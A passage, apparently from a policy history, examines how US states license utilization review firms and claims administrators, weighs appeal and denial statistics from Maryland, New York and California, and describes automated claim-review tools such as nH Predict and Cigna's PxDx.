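The committee found no documented case of a private review program endangering a patient. This was weak reassurance, because it also found almost no systematic evidence about how review affected the quality of care. Purchasers had not asked for any. Review firms had commercial reasons not to publish evaluations, and some were reluctant to publish even good results.

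The committee was undecided about regulation, which Maryland had already adopted. It wanted somebody to weed out incompetent firms and thought some form of oversight advisable, but it feared that hasty rules would lock in ineffective methods or burden review so heavily that employers would turn to harsher ways of saving money.

### Maryland's certificate

In 1988 Maryland required "private review agents", its term for utilization review firms and others doing the same work, to obtain a certificate from the state's health secretary before conducting reviews (Maryland State Archives, *Session Laws, 1988*, 1988). Violating the law was a misdemeanor punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, and each day a violation continued after a first conviction was a new offense. Agents could not disclose patients' medical records. An agent that lost its case before the secretary could appeal to a court.

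The law had a stronger sanction than the fine. A health insurer that reviewed hospital care in Maryland could get a certificate itself, hire a certified agent, or leave the reviewing to the hospital's state-approved program. If it did none of these and then disputed whether a hospital stay was necessary, it had to pay whatever the hospital's reviewers decided. An insurer that used an uncertified firm therefore could not refuse payment for a stay those reviewers approved, and the state did not have to prosecute anyone. The arrangement suited hospitals, since reviewers affiliated with them mostly did not need a certificate.

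Suppose that Birch Review, the firm in Ellen Dunn's case, had applied in 1997. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health* (1998), a bill that prints the law as it then stood, lists what Birch had to file:

- a utilization review plan with its specific criteria, the circumstances in which it would leave review to a hospital, and the way a patient, doctor or hospital could appeal
- the qualifications of its reviewers, its training program and the names of the clinicians who had helped write the criteria
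- its procedures for protecting medical records and for being reachable by patients and doctors
- the materials it gave patients and doctors to explain its rules
- a list of the insurers and other payers it worked for in Maryland

Birch also had to certify that its criteria were objective, clinically valid, compatible with established principles of health care, and flexible enough to allow exceptions. Suppose it approved a rehabilitation hospital only for stroke patients who could manage three hours of therapy a day. Two nurses would usually apply that rule the same way, so it is fairly objective. Whether it is clinically valid depends on evidence that weaker patients do not benefit. If Dunn could manage only two hours but was improving quickly, the criteria would have to let Birch approve her stay.

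Anyone could write to Birch for a copy of its criteria, though Birch could charge a reasonable fee. This gave doctors the access that the Institute of Medicine committee had recommended.

Other rules governed how Birch made decisions. The Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2000), a later bill, prints them beside its proposed changes. Once Birch had the information it needed, it had two working days to decide on a new course of treatment and one to decide on extending a hospital stay. Only a physician, or a panel that included one, could refuse a medical service. If the treating doctor objected, Birch had to reconsider by telephone within 24 hours. Birch had to give written reasons for its final decision on an appeal, citing the criteria behind them, and could not charge for the appeal. If these rules had covered Medi-Cal in 1977, Polonsky would have had a quick and obvious way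 to object.

The state had to refuse a certificate to any applicant that lacked enough nurses or similar staff under proper medical supervision, did not meet the regulations, or could not give satisfactory assurances about confidentiality and office hours. It could revoke a certificate if the firm broke these assurances or any part of the law, but first had to give the firm time to respond and a chance to request a hearing. Because these requirements mostly concerned staffing and procedure, a firm could meet them and keep its certificate even if its refusals to approve care were often wrong, unless the state could trace the errors to bad criteria or a broken rule.

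### From the health department to the insurance commissioner

By 1998 Maryland had certified about 130 private review agents, each paying $1,500 for two years. Legislators moved the program from the health department to the insurance commissioner, effective January 1999. *Health Insurance*, the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' estimate of the bill's cost, projected that the health department would save only one position, at about $59,000 a year, by giving up the whole program. Certification fees brought in $97,500 a year. If the person in that position did most of the work, one employee had been checking the criteria, staffing and procedures of about 130 firms.

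The same act gave patients a new route for complaints, which would have been more useful to Dunn than a report on Birch's staffing. Patients first used the insurer's own grievance process and could then complain to the commissioner, who could consult independent medical experts at the insurer's expense. The insurer had to show that its refusal was correct, and the commissioner could order it to pay for the care.

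Moving the certificate also put complaints about review firms and the firms' criteria in one agency. If an insurance department receives twenty complaints about one firm, it can look up that firm's criteria and ask why. A health department that only handles applications may never see the complaints.

In 2000 Maryland tightened the law again. For several years the state had required review criteria to be objective and clinically valid, and it could penalize a firm if the commissioner, after consulting outside experts, found that its criteria were not. The new act added the use of criteria that failed this standard to a list of prohibited acts, alongside acting without a certificate and obtaining one by deception. Firms also had to send the commissioner any change to existing criteria 30 days before using it, instead of 10 (Maryland State Archives, *Session Laws, 2000*, 2000).

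The 2000 bill also broadened what counted as a refusal. Under the old law, there was no adverse decision if the reviewer and the patient's doctor had reached an agreement, so when a doctor asked for eight days and reluctantly settled for four, the patient had nothing to appeal. The bill deleted that exception, which mattered because reviewers got most of their results by negotiation.

The bill also restricted how firms paid reviewers. The old law had barred financial incentives to deny care only for physicians reviewing mental health and addiction treatment. The bill covered every reviewer who could refuse treatment, and barred firms from paying them in ways that discouraged medically appropriate care. This partly closed the gap left by the managed care exception in the NAIC's rules for claims administrators.

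The 1988 law applied to hospital benefits. The 2000 bill extended the insurers' duty to all health care services and also imposed it on health maintenance organizations and dental plans. An insurer without a certified reviewer would also have to accept the treating doctor's judgment on care outside the hospital.

### Maine, Texas and other early states

The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Register 3rd-party Medical Reimbursement Review Entities* (1989) took a lighter approach. It proposed that review firms register with the state's Bureau of Insurance, pay $100 a year and report their clients, methods, types of staff and complaint procedures. The sponsors wrote that they wanted to give patients and doctors somewhere to check that a firm was legitimate, without discouraging review. As introduced, the bill gave the bureau no explicit power to reject a firm for poor methods, although the bureau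 could set registration criteria by rule.

The same bill required more reporting of results than Maryland's law did. Each year, insurers would have to report how many requests they had reviewed, how often they had cut benefits, how many patients appealed and with what outcome, and any lawsuit that blamed a review for harm. Maine had first required such data in 1987, and the bill made clear that the duty covered group insurance. These figures would let an official notice an insurer that refused far more care than its competitors, whereas Birch's application in Maryland would show an official how Birch intended to work.

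Maine enacted its law in 1989 and amended it in 1995. The SLIHCQ Database, a collection of state health care laws, now lists it as a licensing law (*Me. Stat. tit. 24-A, §§ 2771 through 2774*). According to the same database, South Carolina required a certificate from 1990 (*S.C. Code Ann. § 38-70-20. Certificate to perform activities*), and Oklahoma passed a similar law in 1991 (*Okla. Stat. tit. 36, § 6553. Private review agents*). A 1990 bill in the Alaska Legislature stated its purposes in almost the same words as Maryland's law.

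Texas also acted in 1991. It gave oversight to its insurance regulators from the start, while Maryland began with its health department. Texas law requires a review firm to let the treating doctor discuss the case with a physician before it refuses, whereas Maryland's telephone reconsideration came after the refusal. A conversation beforehand helps the patient more because it can prevent a refusal that would otherwise have to be overturned.

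At least five states, including Texas, had a registration or certificate law by the end of 1991, and more followed. The laws differed in how they treated insurers that did their own reviews. The South Carolina bill exempted insurers and health maintenance organizations because the insurance department already licensed them, and Texas later required them to register. Maryland required insurers to hold a certificate unless they used a certified reviewer.

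All these laws were vulnerable to preemption when a firm reviewed for a self-funded plan. Maryland's definition covered anyone reviewing on behalf of a Maryland business, so as written it reached many employers' plans. The Fifth Circuit's 1993 ruling in *NGS American* did not bind courts in Maryland, but a review firm there could have made the same argument as the Texas third-party administrators.

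### Accreditation by URAC

A review firm with clients across the country now had to complete different forms and follow different rules in several states. In 1990 the industry set up the Utilization Review Accreditation Commission, later known as URAC, with the backing of a managed care trade association. URAC wrote national standards for reviewers' qualifications, appeals, confidentiality and the speed of decisions. Firms applied voluntarily and paid for the assessment. URAC examined their policies, visited their offices and granted fixed-term accreditation to those that passed.

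States then began to accept accreditation as evidence that a firm met their own requirements. Some treated an accredited firm as having met most or all of their standards. Maryland was more cautious. According to Justia's *Maryland Insurance Section 15-10B-03*, its commissioner may count accreditation toward a requirement only if the commissioner has approved the accreditor, the accreditor's standard is at least as strict, and the firm shows that it meets the state's requirement. Members of the public can ask to see any accreditor's report that the commissioner relies on.

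Suppose Birch works in twenty states that all require it to have enough trained nurses supervised by a doctor. With accreditation, URAC checks Birch's staffing once and the twenty state departments read the result instead of each doing its own check. Birch saves money, and a department with one or two people can spend its time on complaints. An accreditor can also employ specialists in review procedures, which a small department can rarely afford.

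States gave up some independence in return. Birch pays URAC, and an accreditor that fails too many applicants may lose customers to a more lenient one. A private board can also change its standards without a vote in any legislature. Accreditation lasts for a term of years, so unless someone complains, the accreditor may not learn of a decline in Birch's work until the next assessment. Maryland's safeguards reduce these risks but also reduce the savings, since department staff must still compare each of URAC's requirements with the state's.

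Accreditation, like the early certificates, mainly tests whether a firm has sound procedures. An accredited firm can still apply an outdated clinical rule to every patient.

### The NAIC's model act and external review

In 1996 the NAIC adopted a model act on utilization review. Its standards resembled Maryland's, with documented clinical criteria, qualified reviewers, time limits, and a ban on pay that encourages inappropriate refusals. Unlike the early states, the NAIC made insurers responsible for monitoring the review firms they hired and ensuring that the firms complied, and the commissioner would hold insurers to account for failures. Texas and Maine each regulated both the review firm and the insurer that hired it.

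External review gave patients a second opinion on their own cases, which regulating the insurer or the utilization review firm did not. In 1998 only six states had given independent review organizations a role, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services. The department noted that a review in Texas cost about $650 and that no organization in Maryland could yet do the work. By 2004, about forty states had external review laws.

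External review suited cases like Wickline's better than licensing did. A vascular specialist could have reviewed her records while she was still in the hospital, but the decision would have been needed within a day or two, so states added expedited reviews for urgent cases. An independent reviewer can also overturn a refusal without proof that the firm was careless, which a patient needs to win a negligence suit.

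### The dispute over liability

*Wickline* had left open the possibility that a patient harmed by a refusal could win compensation in California, and in 1990 the state's appeals court considered such a claim in *Wilson v. Blue Cross of Southern California*. Howard Wilson was in a hospital for depression, drug dependency and anorexia, and his doctor wanted him to stay three or four weeks. A review firm working for his insurer refused to approve more than about ten days. He went home and killed himself less than three weeks later. The court let his family's suit proceed, holding that a jury could find the refusal to be a substantial cause of his death even though his doctor had discharged him. ERISA did not apply to his plan.

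Two years later the Fifth Circuit reached the opposite result in *Corcoran*, because that family's plan did come under ERISA. The federal law lets a patient recover a benefit the plan owed, but Florence Corcoran never received the hospital care United HealthCare refused, so she had no bill for the plan to pay.

In 1997 Texas tried to let patients sue again over treatment decisions. Its Health Care Liability Act required insurers, health maintenance organizations and other managed care companies to use ordinary care in those decisions, and made them liable for harm if they did not, as a negligent doctor would be. Patients generally had to go through independent review before suing, which gave the company a chance to correct its mistake before anyone was hurt. Employers that only bought the coverage were not liable. In 1998 Maryland legislators introduced a bill to create similar liability.

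Insurers argued that states could not regulate ERISA plans this way. An affiliate of Aetna sued, and in 2000 the Fifth Circuit struck down the Texas rules on independent review but left insurers open to suits over the quality of the care they provided. The Supreme Court then settled the independent review question in an Illinois case.

Debra Moran, who had pain and numbness in her shoulder, wanted an operation by a specialist outside her health maintenance organization, Rush Prudential. Rush offered a cheaper procedure by one of its own surgeons. Illinois law entitled her to an independent doctor's opinion and bound Rush to accept it. She paid about $95,000 for the operation herself while the dispute continued. The independent doctor agreed that it had been necessary, and Rush still refused to pay. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for Moran. The majority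 found that the law regulated insurance and that it gave patients no new kind of damages, since Moran would receive only the benefit her plan had promised.

Moran could therefore recover the price of the operation but nothing for the months of pain before it, and a worker in a self-funded plan could not rely on the Illinois law at all. After the ruling, the Fifth Circuit reinstated the Texas rules on independent review.

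The liability half of the Texas act reached the Supreme Court in *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), which joined two patients' suits. Juan Davila's doctor prescribed Vioxx for his arthritis, but Aetna would pay for it only after he had tried a cheaper drug. He took the cheaper drug and had a severe reaction that put him in the hospital. After Ruby Calad had a hysterectomy, a nurse working for her Cigna-run plan decided that she did not qualify for more than one day in the hospital. Calad went home, developed complications and returned to the emergency room.

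All nine justices held that both suits had to be brought under ERISA. The companies had not treated either patient and had only decided what the plan covered, so the justices viewed the suits as claims for benefits. They noted that Davila and Calad could have paid for the care and sued for reimbursement, or asked a court to order coverage at once.

That advice works for a prescription the patient can afford. It helps much less when someone needs three weeks in a rehabilitation hospital, because few families can pay up front and few can find a lawyer and a judge within a day or two of a refusal.

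Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice Stephen Breyer, agreed that the law required this result but urged Congress and the Court to reconsider it. Congress had already tried in 2001, when the House and the Senate each passed a bill that would have let patients sue their health plans for harm, but the two chambers never agreed on a common text.

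## What the licenses achieved by 2025

After *Davila*, most patients in employer plans could not claim damages for a wrongful refusal, so they depended on regulation to prevent the harm. The two licenses that states had built by then can be judged by whether client funds are safer with a licensed TPA, whether licensed review firms wrongly refuse less care, whether regulators remove firms that do bad work, and whether people harmed by a firm can get redress. Any improvement may have other causes, because the same states also passed laws on appeals and external review, and ERISA imposed its own duties on administrators.

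### Client funds

GAO's totals of unpaid claims are poor evidence on this test because they count losses from sham plans that sold coverage without permission. Hawaii, which still had no TPA law in 2018, offers a rough comparison. When its insurance commissioner proposed a law, he cited no failure from the four decades without a license, though the state is small and some losses may never have come to light.

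The rule that probably helps customers most makes the insurer bear the loss of any premiums its TPA has collected. This rule doesn't depend on screening administrators, so a court could enforce it against Alder even if nobody at the insurance department had read Elm's application.

Employers that pool their money or pay their own claims may have no insurer to cover a loss, and some recover money through federal law. In April 2026 a federal court in Illinois ordered Apex Management Group I, which had administered a multiple employer welfare arrangement, and one of its owners to restore at least $1.3 million to more than 700 employer plans (US Department of Labor, *Court orders health plan administrator, owner to pay more than $1.3M*, 2026). That is roughly $1,900 a plan, and few small employers would have sued over that amount on their own. The Department of Labor had filed its complaint almost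 two years earlier.

### Denials in Maryland

Maryland has certified review firms since 1988, and its insurers must report their refusals every quarter. According to the Maryland Insurance Administration's *Health Care Appeals & Grievance Law 2024 Report* (2025), insurers made 111,426 refusals ("adverse determinations") in 2024, 2.1 percent more than in 2023. Patients and their doctors challenged 11,526 of them, about one in ten, through the insurers' own grievance process. The insurers overturned 49.9 percent of the refusals they reconsidered and modified another 3.6 percent.

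A patient who loses at that stage can complain to the insurance commissioner. The department received 1,145 complaints in 2024 and investigated 395. In 264 of the investigated cases (66.8 percent), the department reversed or modified the insurer's decision, or the insurer gave way during the investigation. That is about 24 changed decisions for every 10,000 refusals.

These results were typical. Over ten fiscal years, patients challenged an average of 10 percent of refusals and won 55 percent of the challenges, according to the Maryland Attorney General's office. If certification had steadily reduced bad refusals, one might expect patients to win less often over time, although a constant rate would not prove that it had failed to do so.

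Dunn's refusal would fall into a category that combines physical, occupational and speech therapy with inpatient rehabilitation. Patients challenged 103 of the 4,565 refusals in that category, or 2.3 percent. One insurer, Cigna Health and Life, reported 4,173 of the refusals. CareFirst BlueChoice, which had about two and a half times as many members, reported 129. Cigna or its reviewers may refuse far more therapy than others, or the two insurers may count refusals differently. Maryland's legislators evidently saw a problem with the counting, because in 2025 they asked a workgroup to recommend standard definitions of terms including "adverse decisions", according to Butler's *Appeals and Grievance Presentation for Adverse Decision Workgroup Meeting 2*.

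Until July 2024 insurers did not have to report how many members they covered or how many claims they processed, so the state could not turn its counts into rates. Even the new figures are hard to use, because a patient who accepts a refusal before treatment may never have the treatment, leaving no claim to count.

Hospitals think refusals have become a bigger problem. The Maryland Hospital Association's comment letter, *Workgroup to Study the Rise in Adverse Decisions* (2026), reports that the dollars denied to the state's hospitals grew 47 percent between 2019 and 2024, an increase of about $166 million. Hospitals have an interest in the question, and higher prices would raise the total even if insurers refused the same share of claims.

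Maryland's appeals law also covers fewer people than it used to. When the state enacted it in 1998, 42.8 percent of residents under 65 had insured health benefits. By 2024, about 17.4 percent did. Of the 1,145 complaints that year, 329 were outside the department's jurisdiction, including some from members of self-funded plans.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Maryland's 49.9 percent covers only refusals that somebody challenged, and patients do not challenge refusals at random, so it does not show that insurers are wrong half the time.

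Suppose Birch refuses 1,000 requests, 100 of them wrongly. Patients challenge 80 of the wrong refusals and 80 of the right ones, and reviewers judge every case correctly, so they overturn half. A competitor, Hazel Review, also refuses 1,000 requests, but 400 of them wrongly. Its patients also challenge 80 wrong refusals and 80 right ones, so reviewers again overturn half. Hazel wrongly refuses four times as many requests as Birch but has the same overturn rate.

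Maryland's figures allow a similarly wide range of error rates. If every unchallenged refusal in 2024 was correct, and insurers were right whenever they changed a challenged one, about 5.5 percent of all refusals were wrong. If unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones, about 54 percent were wrong. The grievance counts don't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

A reversal does not always mean that the first reviewer made a mistake. The doctor may have left out a test result and then sent it in with the appeal. In that case, the first reviewer could have been right based on the original file, although a good process would have asked for the missing result before refusing.

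A high overturn rate can even go with fewer final denials. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a study of claims data, compared how payers treated bills for doctors' and other professional services. Medicare Advantage plans initially denied 10.5 percent of claims and reversed 60.8 percent of those denials, while commercial insurers denied 7.8 percent and reversed 46.4 percent. The final denial rates were almost identical, at 4.1 percent for Medicare Advantage and 4.2 percent for commercial insurers. Medicare Advantage plans caused more trouble before the final decision, but someone who saw only the overturn rates would probably have guessed that their final denial rate was much higher.

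### New York's external reviews

New York publishes the results of external appeals, which patients can bring after an insurer upholds its denial. Joseph Dov Bruch of the University of Chicago and colleagues studied 51,394 cases closed between May 2019 and December 2025. Independent reviewers overturned 46.7 percent of them, according to *huge rates of insurance denials get overturned by independent review experts*, a summary by the mental health association MHANYS. The share rose from 38 percent in 2019 to almost 53 percent in 2025, Healthcare Dive reported. Among insurers, the share ranged from about 36 percent at MetroPlus to 85 percent at Centers Plan for Healthy Living.

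The researchers wrote that the trend signals that "upstream oversight may not be functioning as intended". That may be so, but doctors may also have learned which cases win, and the mix of treatments in dispute may have changed. Home health care refusals, for instance, were overturned 78.4 percent of the time. The researchers did not have data on every denial in the state, so they could not calculate how often insurers refused care wrongly.

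To isolate the effect of licensing, a researcher would want to compare states that license review firms with states that don't, before and after the laws took effect, but few states publish outcome data. A *Health Affairs* study of 51,236 independent reviews from 2019 to 2023 covered California, New York, Oregon and Washington, the four states with publicly available data, according to the Becker's article *Health plans losing nearly half of cases that reach independent medical review*. Reviewers overturned 46 percent of the refusals, and the rate varied a good deal by state. That variation can't be attributed to licensing, because the states were selected for publishing results, and differences in who appeals or which plans the reviews cover could also produce it.

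### California before and after compulsory accreditation

California's workers' compensation system provides a closer test, though of accreditation rather than licensing. When a review firm refuses or cuts back an injured worker's treatment, the worker can request an independent medical review, which Maximus, a state contractor, has run since 2013. From July 1, 2018, the state required review firms to hold URAC accreditation.

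In 2025 Maximus received 201,037 applications and issued 152,351 decisions (Insurance Journal, 2026). Its reviewers overturned 10.2 percent of the refusals, down from 12.7 percent in 2024 (California Department of Industrial Relations, 2026). *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes* (Young and Bullis, 2026) gives yearly rates back to 2015, calculated from more than 1.68 million decision letters. Young and Bullis work for the California Workers' Compensation Institute, an industry research body. Their 2024 rate of 12.0 percent is slightly lower than the state's, but a single series is more useful for comparing years.

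| Treatment in dispute | Overturned, 2015–2017 | Overturned, 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs | 8.6% | 9.0% |
| Physical therapy | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| Injections | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Surgery | 11.6% | 13.5% |
| All treatments | 9.9% | 10.0% |

*Simple averages of the yearly rates in Young and Bullis. The table omits 2018 because the requirement began halfway through it.*

The overall rate at which reviewers overturned refusals hardly changed. After 2018 they overturned fewer refusals of injections but more refusals of surgery and physical therapy. If accreditation had made firms more accurate across the board, one would expect overturns to fall for all three.

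Other changes complicate the comparison. In late 2017 and early 2018 California adopted new guidelines on opioids and chronic pain and a list of drugs that doctors could prescribe without prior review. Drug disputes fell from 47.8 percent of the total in 2017 to 30.5 percent in 2025. The same law that required accreditation also exempted some treatment in the first 30 days after an injury from prior review. Together these reforms changed which refusals reached Maximus, which could hide a real improvement or a real decline. Firms already accredited in 2017 would also have had little to change.

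Young and Bullis conclude that independent review confirmed the accuracy of review decisions in nearly 90 percent of cases, but that figure covers only disputed cases. In 2025, 81 physicians, 1 percent of those with requests in dispute, accounted for 42 percent of the disputed requests. If those physicians often ask for treatment that the state's guidelines do not support, they lower the overturn rate for every review firm. Some workers' lawyers also made it their policy to appeal virtually every refusal. New York patients, by contrast, must first contest a refusal with their insurer, and many presumably drop weak cases. The difference between California's 10 percent overturn rate and New York's 53 percent is therefore not evidence that California's review firms are five times as accurate.

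### What reversed the refusals

The reversals in Maryland came from appeal rights. The insurer had to reconsider when a patient objected, and the commissioner could order it to pay. Both duties fall on the insurer, so they would work the same way if Birch held no certificate. The same 1998 act created the complaint process and moved the certificates to the commissioner, so it is hard to separate their effects from later outcomes alone.

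Certification may still have helped patients. A patient can contest a refusal more effectively when it gives reasons and cites the criteria behind it, and Maryland required both. But a legislature could impose those rules on insurers directly, without certifying review firms.

Help from a state office also makes a difference. In the 2025 fiscal year, the Maryland Attorney General's office closed 449 mediated appeals and grievances. It got 52 percent of the medical necessity refusals among them overturned or modified. Since nine in ten refusals go unchallenged, many of these patients might not have gotten far without the office's help.

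Members of self-funded plans get their right to external review from the Affordable Care Act, since no state license covers the plan. The reviewers' decisions are binding, according to *Independent Review Organization and Proton Therapy*.

### Finding and removing bad firms

Counts of suspensions, revocations and fines would be the most direct evidence on whether states remove bad firms. Maryland's annual report on its appeals law counts denials, grievances and complaints, but not actions against review firms' certificates. Young and Bullis count disputes. Neither source therefore shows whether licensing removes bad firms.

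Another weakness of the denial figures as a tool for supervision is that they are not broken down by intermediary. Maryland reports refusals by insurer, and the New York researchers also compared insurers. California's decision letters let researchers identify the doctors whose requests are disputed most often, but the database that Young and Bullis built from them does not record which firm refused each request.

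Reporting appeal results by insurer can hide a bad intermediary. Suppose Birch reviews for six insurers and accounts for a tenth of the refusals that patients appeal at each. Appeal reviewers overturn 80 percent of Birch's refusals and 40 percent of everyone else's. Each insurer's overall rate is then 44 percent, compared with 40 percent if Birch were as good as the rest. Nobody comparing the insurers would notice a problem, and each insurer might dismiss the difference as chance. An official who could see Birch's results across all six would notice it at once.

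California has started to close this gap. Under rules that took effect on April 1, 2026, a refusal must name the review organization and confirm its URAC accreditation, according to Young and Bullis. In principle, the state could now calculate an overturn rate for each firm.

Even a regulator with good information would find it hard to revoke a large firm's license. If a state barred an administrator with thousands of clients, those clients would have to move their claims elsewhere, and patients could wait longer for payment during the move. A commissioner may reasonably prefer a fine or a promise to change. The threat of revocation is more credible against a small firm, which is easier to replace.

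### UMR and redress for patients

On July 31, 2023, the Labor Department sued UMR, a Wisconsin subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group and the country's largest third-party administrator of medical claims. The suit alleged that UMR routinely denied claims for emergency room care and urine drug tests in at least 2,136 self-funded plans (US Department of Labor 2023). It relied on ERISA, which requires fiduciaries to act prudently and in the interest of a plan's members. A fiduciary is someone who controls a plan's management or assets, or has discretion in running it.

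The two sides settled in mediation, and a federal judge signed the settlement on March 19, 2025, according to Law360's *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) required UMR to pay at least $20.25 million or ensure that others paid it. UMR admitted no wrongdoing. It stated that it no longer used the two disputed policies and promised not to bring them back unless the law changed to allow them.

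Under the settlement, a patient who had paid $200 for a drug test that UMR refused to cover would receive $68.85 within 90 days of the order if she accepted a release of her claims. She could get up to $103.27 more by sending proof of payment within 165 days, for a total of at most $172.12. For emergency care, UMR had to reprocess claims under the plan's terms if the patient's employer was still a client. If the employer was no longer a client, the patient had to apply with receipts and could recover at most $353.22 per claim.

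Most of this cost fell on UMR's clients, the employers' plans that hired it, because the order provides for UMR to charge them for the benefit payments. This has some logic, since the plans owed the benefits in the first place. UMR had to pay the administrative costs and a civil penalty. The penalty applied only to the drug test payments, and the department agreed to cut it from 20 percent to 10 percent. If total payments came to the $20.25 million minimum, the penalty could not have exceeded about $2 million, a modest financial deterrent for a firm of UMR's size.

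Nevertheless, the case did several things that a state license could not easily have done. One order covered plans across the country, including self-funded plans, which state insurance law mostly cannot reach. It also ended two policies that affected many patients, including those who had never appealed. The US Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) based the department's authority entirely on ERISA, and the settlement did not depend on whether UMR held a license anywhere.

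Patients received the price of the benefits they had been refused, or in some cases less. Under the settlement, a patient could not claim for harm she suffered because she avoided the emergency room after an earlier refusal.

### Tiara Yachts and redress for employers

Tiara Yachts, a boat manufacturer, hired Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan to administer its self-funded health plan and sued it in 2022. The company alleged that Blue Cross overpaid some medical bills with the plan's money and then collected a fee for recovering the overpayments (Sellers 2025, *Appeals court revives Tiara Yachts' ERISA case*).

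These allegations concern client funds, but TPA licensing was not designed to prevent this kind of harm. Separate accounts and bonds guard against an administrator that takes or loses money, but do little about one that overpays the hospital that treated the patient. The NAIC guideline's restriction on savings-based pay addresses a related conflict of interest, but the guideline does not require a license to administer ERISA plans.

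On May 21, 2025, the Sixth Circuit reversed a trial court's dismissal of an ERISA suit over healthcare fees. It held that a third-party administrator (TPA) can be an ERISA fiduciary if it has enough control over a plan's assets, even when it acts under a contract (Camp, Wozniak and Perkowski, 2025, *Federal Appeals Court Reverses Dismissal of ERISA Healthcare Fee Suit*). The ruling matters because administrators often argue that they only carry out the terms their clients agreed to. If that defense always worked, an employer would have trouble holding a TPA responsible for how its payment system handled the plan's money.

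The First Circuit was less receptive in an earlier case. It held that Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts was not a fiduciary when it administered a union health fund under a contract that specified how to apply its negotiated prices (The Source on Healthcare Price and Competition, *Litigation & Enforcement Highlights*). The Sixth Circuit does not always rule for employers either. In July 2025 it upheld Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan's victory over a tribe, the Grand Traverse Band, which alleged that the insurer had caused the tribe's health plan to overpay for treatment (Muyskens 2025, *6th Circ. Upholds Blue Cross Win In Mich. Tribal Fraud Dispute*).

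Still, the *Tiara Yachts* ruling preceded other lawsuits and may have encouraged them. Wesco, a chain of gas station convenience stores, filed a proposed class action against the Michigan insurer in June 2025 over its fees for fixing billing mistakes. On July 29, 2026, the judge who is also hearing Tiara's case let Wesco's suit go ahead, according to Becker's *BCBS Michigan to face proposed class action over shared savings fees*. He rejected arguments that Wesco had sued too late, that its allegations were too speculative, and that it had given up its claims.

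Neither employer has won on the merits. Tiara Yachts' *Plaintiff/Counter-Defendant's Motion to Compel Production of Provider Contracts* (2026) shows that in August 2026, four years after suing, Tiara was still asking the court to make Blue Cross hand over its contracts with hospitals and doctors, its settlement reports and its policies. An insurance examiner with authority over the plan could have asked for the same records without a lawsuit. But under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning in *NGS American*, ERISA blocks states from inspecting an administrator's work for self-funded plans, which leaves inspection to the Labor Department or the employer. If Tiara wins, the money will go back to its health plan, and workers whose treatment the plan refused will get nothing extra.

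## 2019–2026: AI enters licensed claims and treatment review

### Phone insurance

Licensing laws for claims work generally assumed that a person decided each claim. Phone insurance became an early exception. Claims for lost or cracked phones are simple and usually for a few hundred dollars. Laws on adjusters, who investigate and settle claims, could have required a license for every call-center worker who typed in the details, but several states exempted those workers and allowed a computer to settle the claim. Florida's exemption dates from 2012, according to Counsel Stack's *Florida § 626.8685*.

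The North Carolina General Assembly's *Claims handling for portable consumer electronic devices* defines an "automated claims adjudication system" as a preprogrammed computer system that collects the data, calculates the payment and produces the final resolution of the claim. Only a licensed adjuster, a licensed insurance agent or someone they supervise may use it. The system must follow the state's rules on paying claims and be "certified as compliant with this section by a licensed adjuster" who is also an officer of a licensed business. The Florida Senate publishes a version with the same three conditions, and its *Portable electronics insurance claims; exemption; licensure restriction* (2023) lets one licensed person supervise up to 25 unlicensed workers. Utah has a similar law, as Counsel Stack's *Portable electronics adjusting* (2026) shows. Oregon's definition, in Public.Law's *Exemptions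 from adjuster licensing requirement*, leaves out the certification requirement.

Suppose the program denies a claim for an $800 phone because a programmer miscoded the rule on water damage. The insurer still owes the customer the $800. The regulator can act against the licensed business that used the program and the officer who certified it, because both hold licenses it can take away. The company that wrote the program needs no license, and the definitions place no duty on it.

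The certificate confirms that the system complies with the law, but the definitions set no error rate and require no test. An officer can at least read a preprogrammed system's rules before signing. A model trained on millions of past cases has no such list of rules, so a similar certificate for Cedar AI's model would depend on testing its results.

### nH Predict

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages the care that Medicare Advantage patients receive after leaving a hospital. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of about six million earlier patients. It uses facts such as her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities to estimate how long she will need care and when she can go home. A prediction made on admission cannot allow for an infection that she develops in the second week, so a great deal depends on how readily staff depart from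 it. The health news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth's staff to keep nursing home stays within 1 percent of the predicted length.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for post-acute care. UnitedHealth refused 8.7 percent of these requests in 2019 and 22.7 percent in 2022, according to an account of the report published by the North Dakota Legislative Assembly (2025). Its refusal rate for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold. The increase coincided with UnitedHealth's use of nH Predict, which the subcommittee treated as a likely cause.

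Other changes in the market may have contributed to the rise in refusals, since Politico (2024) reported that Humana's refusal rate for a similar type of care rose 54 percent over the same period. These rates also count only refusals of requests made in advance, so they would miss a patient whose stay the insurer approved and then cut short on the predicted date. That is the harm one would most expect from a tool that predicts length of stay, and patients' families have sued UnitedHealth over this use of the tool.

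UnitedHealth's insurers held state insurance licenses and federal Medicare contracts. State regulators learned little about nH Predict through licensing, because federal law overrides state rules for Medicare Advantage except those on licensing and solvency. They could check the insurers' finances, but not whether naviHealth's staff were following the predictions too closely. The public learned the refusal rates because a Senate subcommittee demanded the insurers' records. Since 2024, federal rules have required these insurers to judge medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, so they cannot end a stay just because the predicted length has passed.

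### PxDx

Cigna, which covered or administered plans for 18 million people, used a much simpler system on bills for care that patients had already received. PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compared each test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable. For example, it flagged a claim for a vitamin D test if the patient's diagnosis was not on the list. A Cigna doctor could then reject flagged claims in batches. According to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, former employees said these doctors did not see any patient records.

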